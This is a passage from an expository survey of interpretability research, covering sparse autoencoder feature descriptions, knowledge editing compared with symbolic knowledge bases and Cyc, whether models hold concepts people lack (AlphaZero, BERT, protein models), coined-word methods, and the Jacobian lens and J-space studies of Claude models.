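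Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate both kinds of description from the weights, without running any text through the model. If eᵢ is the latent's encoder vector, dᵢ its decoder direction, E(t) the embedding of token t and g(t) the output vector for t, then

input score of t = eᵢ · E(t)

output score of t = dᵢ · g(t)

The first score is high for tokens whose embeddings would activate the latent. The second is high for tokens that the latent would make more likely if later layers passed its contribution on unchanged. Liu and Deng also apply the model's final normalisation to dᵢ. They count a latent as semantic if its top tokens form a coherent group, such as variants of one word.

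In Llama 3.1 8B, the input scores identified many semantic latents in the first layers and hardly any after the first third of the model. The output scores identified almost none at the start and over 50% in the last layer. An early latent may therefore have a clear input description but no clear output description, and a late latent the reverse. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and outputs, and both its scores were high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. A latent can also affect the model in ways that neither score measures, for example by changing which earlier positions the next layer attends to.

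Liu and Deng then set semantic latents to zero and measured how much the score changed for the token each was supposed to promote. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the score changed more than when they removed another latent of matched size, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1 compared with 0.02 to 0.13. This confirms that later layers don't cancel the direct effect, but the comparison is lenient because there was no reason to expect the other latent to affect that token.

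Meng, Guo and colleagues (*SAEVerbalizer*, 2026) trained a language model to label a latent when the latent's decoder direction was added to the model's activations. For their largest model, the labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of new latents in one test set and 80.5% in another. At a late layer of the smallest model, they agreed for 5.5% and 10%. But the training labels were derived from passages that activate each latent, so the model learns to predict descriptions of a latent's inputs from its output direction. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't show that either label is correct.

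### The same symbol and a similar direction

Two occurrences of `paris` are the same symbol because they match character for character, so a rule that finds `capital(france, paris)` in one place and `located(louvre, paris)` in another can join them. But if one person enters `burma` and another enters `myanmar`, the interpreter treats them as two countries until someone adds a fact or rule connecting them. It also can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas if both are written `paris`, so a fact that places the Louvre in one also places it in the other.

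A language model also starts with exact identity, because every occurrence of the token "Paris" has the same embedding. Later layers change the vector according to context, so occurrences are then compared by how similar their vectors are. Harnad distinguishes discrimination, which is judging how alike two things are, from identification, which is deciding whether something belongs to a category. Vectors support discrimination directly, but identification also requires a boundary between the vectors that belong to a category and those that don't.

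Researchers often count two directions as the same when their cosine similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, such as the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used to match latents from different training runs. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C, but matching by threshold doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three directions lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The cosine between neighbours is 0.77, so the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third don't match because their cosine is only 0.17.

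Comparing layers is harder still. Of the 106 labels that appeared more than once in McCann's data, 60 occurred in at least two layers. McCann concludes that latents with the same label in different layers can't be the same feature, because a sparse autoencoder describes only one layer. That is true of latents, but a model might still carry one variable through several layers along changing directions, a possibility that crosscoders allow for. Deciding whether it does requires evidence about how one layer's state produces the next, which a shared label doesn't provide.

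### Moving the capital to Lyon

Suppose France moves its capital to Lyon, and the knowledge base contains

```
capital(france, paris).
located(louvre, paris).
home(president_of_france, paris).

in_capital(X, C) :- capital(C, T), located(X, T).
```

If someone replaces the first line with `capital(france, lyon)`, the interpreter can no longer prove that the Louvre is in the French capital, which is correct. But the knowledge base still places the president's home in Paris, because an edit affects only what the rules derive from the edited fact, and no rule connects the president's home with the capital.

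If the interpreter had earlier stored `in_capital(louvre, france)` as a fact, deleting the first line wouldn't remove it. Truth maintenance systems, which date from the 1970s, solve this by recording the reasons for each conclusion and withdrawing the conclusion when those reasons no longer hold.

Contradictions are harder to handle. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, adapt an example in which John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. It follows that Massaguassú is in Portugal, but then we learn that it is in Brazil. We have to give up at least one of the three original beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which. The standard theory of belief revision, AGM, sets out conditions that a rational revision should meet. Applying it requires a ranking of which beliefs to give up first, and the theory offers little guidance on where to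 get one. Exact revision is also co-NP-complete, so in the worst case the time taken by every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

In a language model there is no line to delete. ROME, a widely used editing method, treats an MLP matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k. To change the capital, it takes the key k* that the model computes at "France" and finds a value v* that leads to the answer "Lyon". The new matrix is

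W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ, where u · k* = 1

so W′k* = v*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by

W′k − Wk = (u · k)(v* − Wk*)

If k* and u are both (1, 0), the key (0.8, 0.6) receives 80% of the change, and the key (0, 1) receives none. This is useful if (0.8, 0.6) is the key for "the French Republic", but harmful if it is the key for Belgium. ROME chooses u to disturb typical keys as little as possible, but with more keys than dimensions it can't leave them all unchanged. The graded similarity that lets the model generalise also spreads the edit. The formula also has no term for the logical consequences of the new fact. "Lyon is the capital of" produces a key at "Lyon", which may not be similar to the key at "France", so the edit may not change the answer, whereas `capital(france, lyon)` answers questions in both directions.

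### Whether the consequences follow

RippleEdits, a benchmark from 2024, tests edits on six criteria. Five of them apply to the new capital.

| Criterion | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which country has Lyon as its capital? | France |
| Compositionality I | In which region is the capital of France? | Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes |
| Compositionality II | What is the capital of the country where Victor Hugo was born? | Lyon |
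| Subject aliasing | What is the capital of the French Republic? | Lyon |
| Relation specificity | What is the currency of France? | The euro |

The sixth, preservation, concerns relations that can have several correct answers, such as siblings, where adding one sibling shouldn't remove the others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. The editing method MEMIT often failed to insert the new fact when a name consisted of several tokens. RippleEdits scores an edit's consequences only if the new fact was inserted, so two methods may be scored on different sets of facts. The paper therefore draws no strong conclusion about side effects.

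Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, extracted rules from a knowledge graph and used a language model to turn them into questions about the consequences of edits. They report a gap of up to 24% between direct and entailed knowledge, and conclude that existing methods insert facts accurately but often fail to update what follows from them. For ROME on one dataset, the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of the given and expected answers, fell from 16.4 on direct questions to 8.7 on entailed ones for GPT-2 Medium, and from 10.2 to 6.1 for GPT-2 Large. But 16.4 out of 100 is a very poor score for the edited facts, and on a second dataset neither model gave any exact answers, even to the direct questions. The edits hadn't clearly worked, so these figures are weak evidence about their consequences.

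Some of the test's questions also rely on doubtful rules. One asks for Carl Sagan's occupation based on a rule about items that share a thumbnail image. In the paper's main example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, and a rule that spouses share citizenship requires her husband to become Australian. A knowledge base with this rule would immediately draw that conclusion, which would probably be false. A language model that left the husband British would fail the test, even though its answer would be more sensible.

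The broader worry also has support beyond this benchmark. According to *BeliefShift* (2026), Hase and colleagues argued that current editing methods lack the consistency and locality that trustworthy belief revision requires.

### The cost of writing it all down

The knowledge base looks better in most of these comparisons, but someone has to build it. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, because the expert systems of the time were brittle, meaning that they worked well within a narrow field but failed absurdly outside it. In his example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases would diagnose a rusty car with measles. Lenat thought the remedy was to write down the everyday knowledge that such programs lacked, such as the fact that cars don't catch diseases.

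Cyc had about a million assertions by 1994 and about 24.5 million by 2017. By then the work, much of it done by hand, had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Because general statements have exceptions and facts change, Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts called microtheories. Each microtheory should be internally consistent but may contradict others, and someone has to decide which one each assertion belongs to. For example, vampires can exist in a context for fiction, and the seat of the French government can be Vichy in a context for 1941.

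Even at this size, Cyc can draw a conclusion only if somebody has entered the facts and rules it needs. Otherwise it may give no answer. Simpler systems can do worse, because many treat whatever they can't prove as false. The four-line knowledge base above would answer "no" if asked whether the Louvre is in Europe. A language model would almost certainly get this right, although no one wrote a rule for it, but it also tends to answer questions about subjects its training text barely covered, which produces confident mistakes. Independent tests of Cyc are scarce, partly because most of it is proprietary, so it is hard to say how much of the brittleness was removed by the work of building it.

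## Whether models hold concepts that people lack

A variable inside a neural network can be novel in at least three senses, and evidence for the first two doesn't establish the third. This matters when people cite cases like the generation unit in Hinton's network as evidence that neural networks have concepts of their own.

In the first sense, a variable is novel if the designers didn't specify it. Hinton's unit qualifies, as do "mine" and "yours" in the Othello model, although people already had all of these concepts. In the second sense, only the encoding is novel. For example, people can add, but they don't do it on paper by placing numbers on circles at five frequencies. The regions that Xiong describes also belong here, because the categories they encode come from WordNet. The experiment therefore couldn't find a category that WordNet lacks.

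In the third sense, people lack the concept itself, not just a word for it. English speakers could recognise pleasure at another person's misfortune long before they borrowed "Schadenfreude" from German. A better test than having a word is whether people can sort new cases the way the variable does, either unaided or with a short description. The description has to be short because a long enough list can specify any set of inputs. The model must also use the variable, because an arbitrary set of inputs isn't a concept. By this test, the latent for base64 strings that decode to ordinary text isn't a new concept, although it puzzled the researchers who found it.

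### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence for the third sense comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned only from games against itself, so it had no human concepts to copy. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in its network and tried to teach them to people.

Researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero by starting with positions where its search preferred one line of play to another. For each candidate concept, they looked for a sparse direction that scored the network's activations along the preferred line above those along the inferior one. They then tested whether each concept could be taught and whether it was novel. To test the first, they trained an earlier, weaker version of the network on positions that exemplified the concept, and kept the concept only if this version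 then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test novelty, they kept a direction only if it could be reconstructed better from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games.

Four leading grandmasters each tried to solve positions chosen to illustrate the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

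This is close to the test we want, because it measures how experts sort cases before and after they see examples. But only four players took part, each solved a small number of positions, and no control group studied other strong moves for as long. The players may have learned that AlphaZero often prefers a surprising quiet move, which would help them on the new positions even if they hadn't grasped a particular concept. They may also have learned to weigh familiar concepts differently, such as space against material. The novelty filter doesn't rule this out, because it compares activations from two collections of games, not the players' ideas.

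The study also selects for concepts that people can learn. A concept that the weaker network couldn't learn from examples would have failed the first filter, however useful it was to AlphaZero.

### Groups without a label and findings in biology

The examples from language models are weaker. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped the activations of words in BERT, an early transformer, by similarity and compared the groups with existing classifications, such as parts of speech and semantic tags. Some groups matched none of these classifications. Others mixed several properties, such as a meaning and a word ending.

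The researchers call these concepts novel, but their examples include categories of animals and demographic groups. People already know these categories, though linguists' tag sets may not list them. A group that doesn't match an ontology is therefore evidence that the ontology is incomplete, and BERT's groups are novel only in the first sense.

Models trained on biological data seem more promising, because protein sequences and DNA contain regularities that people haven't yet described. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein language model. One latent responded to a known sequence motif called the Nudix box. It was also active on a protein whose entry in a standard database didn't mention the motif, and information from another database supported the motif's presence. This was a new finding about the protein, but it involved a concept that biologists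 already had. Other latents responded consistently to patterns that match no existing annotation. That makes them candidates for the third sense, but the patterns still need to be tested biologically.

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (Goodfire, 2026) examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. It reported that the model relied largely on the lengths of the fragments, and that a simpler classifier built on those lengths also worked for an independent group of patients. If that holds up, people have learned something about the disease from a model's internal states. But they could understand the finding at once because they already had the concept of fragment length, so the model may have discovered a new relation between familiar variables without having any concepts that people lack.

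### Coining words for a model's concepts

If a model has a concept that people lack, describing it in existing words may distort it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words instead. They add a token to the model's vocabulary and train only that token's embedding, using examples of responses that do or don't show the concept. People can then use the new word in a prompt like any other.

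Their first tests used one new word to control the length of answers and another to make answers more varied. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained words for flattery, wrong answers and other concepts. They also asked the model what each word meant. To check each explanation, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect.

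All these concepts were familiar, since the researchers had to choose examples of them. The tests show that one new embedding is enough to control a concept, but they can't show that the method captures a concept people lack. Some of the model's explanations do provide some evidence that it might. They contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, existing words that seem unrelated to the concept but change the model's behaviour in much the same way. The model evidently groups some words differently from people.

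A person can also use a coined word without having the concept. They could put the word in a prompt and get the desired effect without being able to say which new answers it applies to. The chess study tested this second ability by giving the players new positions.

### The Jacobian lens

To coin a word, researchers start from a concept and look for a vector. They can also start from words already in a model's vocabulary and look for the internal directions that make the model more likely to produce them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) does this for several of Anthropic's Claude models, using a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

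Suppose we change the activation h at one layer and position by a small amount. The final vectors at this position and later ones then change too. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes the relation, with one entry for the effect of each coordinate of h on each coordinate of a final vector. The Jacobian is different for every prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand prompts resembling ordinary training text, which gives one matrix J for each layer:

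J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

As before, let g(y) be the output vector for token y. Leaving aside a final normalisation, the lens gives y the score

g(y) · (Jh) = v_y · h, where v_y = Jᵀg(y)

The vector v_y is the J-lens vector for y. Applying the lens amounts to replacing all the later layers with J and then listing the highest-scoring tokens.

A small example shows why J helps. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" by the vector (0, 1), later layers exchange the two coordinates, and the output vector for "spider" is (1, 0). The logit lens, an older method, multiplies the activation directly by the output vector and gives a score of 0. The J-lens first applies J, which exchanges the coordinates, so it gives a score of 1. The J-lens vector for "spider" is therefore (0, 1).

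The averaging matters because the effect of a direction depends on the prompt. Strengthening the direction for France may mainly make "Paris" more likely when the question is about a capital, and "French" when it is about a language. Across a thousand prompts, these prompt-specific effects should largely average out, leaving a general tendency to say "France". Even with as few as ten prompts, the J-lens recovered known intermediate concepts better than the logit lens.

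### The J-space

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They limit the number of vectors because the full set is overcomplete and can span the whole residual stream. For an activation outside the J-space, they search for the nearest such sum and call it the activation's J-space component. A sparse autoencoder decomposes activations in a similar way, but it has to learn its directions, whereas the J-lens directions and their names come from the model's weights and vocabulary.

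Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache stress that the J-space isn't a linear subspace. The sum of two activations that each use 25 vectors may need 50 and so fall outside the J-space.

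The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it was important for some tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" coordinates, the model answered 6.

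They tested whether the J-space component of a concept's vector matters more than the rest. They built the vectors without using the lens, by averaging activations from suitable prompts, then split each one into its J-space component and a remainder and used each part to replace one concept with another. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it answered questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider.

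| Vectors used for the exchange | New item among the model's top five words | Answer changes to fit the new intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The remainder contained about 93% of the variance in the first experiment and roughly 85% to 90% in the second. Later layers can also use the remainder to write the concept back into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this by holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, the 5% fell to zero and the 28% to 6%. The second experiment is more informative because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says, so an effect on naming is almost guaranteed.

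For questions about countries, such as the capital or language of France, the exchange produced the right new answer in 42 of 48 cases. For questions about small numbers, it never did at normal strength. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the tokens for numerals.

### What suppressing it impairs

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suppressed the J-space by finding the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a range of layers, and removing the activation's component along each. They left alone the vectors for tokens that the model was already likely to output next, so that the test would measure something other than the ability to produce a word.

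With the heaviest suppression, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 also got worse at translating, summarising, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions, and did much worse on these tasks than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did without suppression. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical and finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Written steps apparently replace some of what the J-space would otherwise hold.

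The researchers summarise the difference as flexible versus automatic processing. They concede that they can't predict which kind a new task will involve, so for now the distinction partly restates the results.

Models track the length of a line to decide where to break it, but whether that length appears in the J-space can depend on the task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply continued a text, no number words appeared in its J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change its line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, number words appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

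### What lies outside it

Most features also lie outside the J-space, at least judging by the latents of sparse autoencoders. For each latent, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues measured how much its decoder direction concentrates on a small number of J-lens vectors. After they excluded latents that merely promote the next token, the share that passed their threshold peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. This estimate depends on the quality of the dictionaries, since a latent may combine parts that belong inside the J-space with parts that don't.

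The other 85% can also represent concepts that people have. The examples include a latent for the variable in a loop that counts down, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and one for section headings in academic papers. Each is easy to understand from a short description. Grammatical tense can be outside the J-space too. Past-tense sentences moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations, even with any J-space component removed from the probe, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. A direction is outside the J-space when it doesn't line up with a few words the model is disposed to say, and this doesn't show whether people understand what the direction represents.

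### From tokens to phrases

The lens can only identify concepts that a single token can express. In one test, the unstated intermediate step was photosynthesis, but the lens showed only the fragment "phot". In a conversation about blackmail, it showed "black", and the reader had to guess the rest.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues offer two extensions. For their *template lens*, they listed about 12,700 words and had Claude write passages leading up to each one. They computed each word's vector from the model's average activation just before the word would appear, adjusted for how activations vary in general. Swapping the vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But this lens sometimes shows the model's eventual answer instead of the intermediate step, and researchers have to choose the words in advance.

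Their *oracle lens* replaces the fixed list with a second model trained to propose phrases whose vectors together reconstruct the activation. For a piece of faulty code, one of the proposed phrases was "delete keys while iterating", which describes the fault. On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variance, after rescaling to stop the largest directions from dominating.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, propose a method that takes less computation and needs no second model. The J-lens supplies a first token, such as "black", and the model itself completes the phrase using the prompt, for example as "black hole". The model then processes each candidate phrase in a fixed sentence, which yields a vector to compare with the original activation. They tested the method in five open models on 2,400 prompts, each with an unstated concept several tokens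 long. On average, the right concept was among the top ten entries for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with a newer lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens.

The main difficulty was proposing the right phrase. When Gong and colleagues added it to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts. They could add it because they already knew which phrase they were looking for, which nobody could do for a concept with no established phrase.

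Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, writes in the outside commentary that he is persuaded models have a space for intermediate variables, and he reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But he regards the J-lens as an approximation to that space and expects it to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. He thinks it very unlikely that the model's concepts match tokens one to one. For instance, many models split numbers into digits but probably still have a direction for twenty-two. He also describes preliminary evidence that Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" become active in Qwen on ambiguous sentences and affect how it processes them, a role most people would not have guessed for such an ordinary phrase.

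### Whether models converge

One argument against the third sense starts from similarities between models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a shared representation of the world that produced the data. The argument is that if people represent the same world, better models should develop concepts more like ours.

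For each item, such as a picture with its caption, their main measure lists the most similar items according to a vision model and according to a language model, then counts how many appear on both lists. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. Huh, Cheung and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to interpret a score this far from 1.

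Later tests have had mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from one text embedding model into those of another without training on matched pairs. The translations had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the true vectors, which would be impossible if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways. However, all of these models were text models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the size of a network can inflate similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the overlap in which items are neighbours remained.

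Even strong convergence would not settle whether models hold concepts that people lack. The scores average over many items, so a variable that matters for one input in ten thousand barely affects them. Models can also agree with each other on a concept that people lack. Two chess programs that learn from self-play might discover the same strategic idea before any human player does. Finding the idea in both programs would suggest that it reflects something about chess rather than an accident of one training run, which would strengthen the case for a new concept.

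The argument has more force for language models, because their shared source is text that people wrote. Training is unlikely to make a language model encode a distinction that didn't affect what people wrote. But a distinction can affect people's writing without their noticing. For example, native speakers follow rules of word order that they couldn't state. A language model could have a variable for such a regularity, and linguists might then learn the concept from the model.

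### Concepts that labelling leaves out

The other counterargument is that the methods favor familiar concepts. Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe for it, and those who use dictionary learning usually keep the latents that a person or a language model can describe and set the rest aside as uninterpretable. A latent for an unfamiliar concept would look like a latent with no pattern, so the published examples would be familiar even if a model had many concepts that people lack.

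The J-lens takes this selection further because it shows only tokens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues report that the readouts usually make sense in the layers where the J-space is active, but some don't. These might be noise from the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that the researchers failed to recognise. They haven't measured how often this happens.

Ordinary words in a readout might also represent an unfamiliar concept. When the model read a list of animals, its J-space filled with animal words, including many not on the list. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category through its members. People already have a name for this category, but if the model grouped words by a property that nobody had noticed, the readout would be a list of familiar words with no obvious connection.

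This objection means that the shortage of unfamiliar concepts in published work is weak evidence against them. The objection doesn't show that they exist, because an uninterpretable latent may simply be a bad one, and dictionaries contain many bad latents. Researchers could distinguish an unfamiliar concept from a bad latent without labeling it, by testing whether the latent recurs in dictionaries trained from other random seeds, whether removing it makes the model worse on new data, and whether a weaker network improves after training on examples of it, as in the chess study. If a latent passed all three tests, people could try to learn it from the same examples. How well they sorted new cases would show whether they had learned the concept, even if nobody had a word for it yet.
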